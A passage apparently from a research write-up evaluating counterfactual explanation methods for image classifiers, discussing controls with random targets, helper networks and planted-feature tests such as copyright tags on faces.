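| ConvNeXt | AlexNet | 6% | 23% | 36% |

In every row, the trained target and the helper together scored higher than the sum of their separate scores. This suggests that cone projection does more than copy the helper, and that the target's gradient may strengthen features the helper has begun to introduce. However, the results varied widely between pairs of classes, and the judges may have responded to invisible patterns that fool several networks. When AlexNet, an older network, was the judge, the helper with a random target got more than half of the full method's score.

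The paper recommends discarding every counterfactual that doesn't flip the target. This would have removed all the pictures made for the random network, but it would keep pictures in which a faint pattern, rather than the visible change, flips a trained target.

The papers that tested ACE, DiME and SCE on planted features report no control of this kind for those methods. For ACE and DiME, one could set the classifier's gradient to zero and leave everything else the same. Any remaining change to the image would come from the diffusion model.

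SCE needs a different control because it uses a smoothed copy of the classifier. In Zeid and Bender's version, the copy learns partly from the dataset's labels, and in a planted-feature test those labels match the cue. The copy could therefore learn to use the copyright tag even if the original classifier ignored it. SCE would keep searching until the original's label flipped, but the counterfactual might still contain a tag. One could check this by training the original on faces without tags and the copy on faces with them. If tags then appeared in the counterfactuals, they would have come from the copy.
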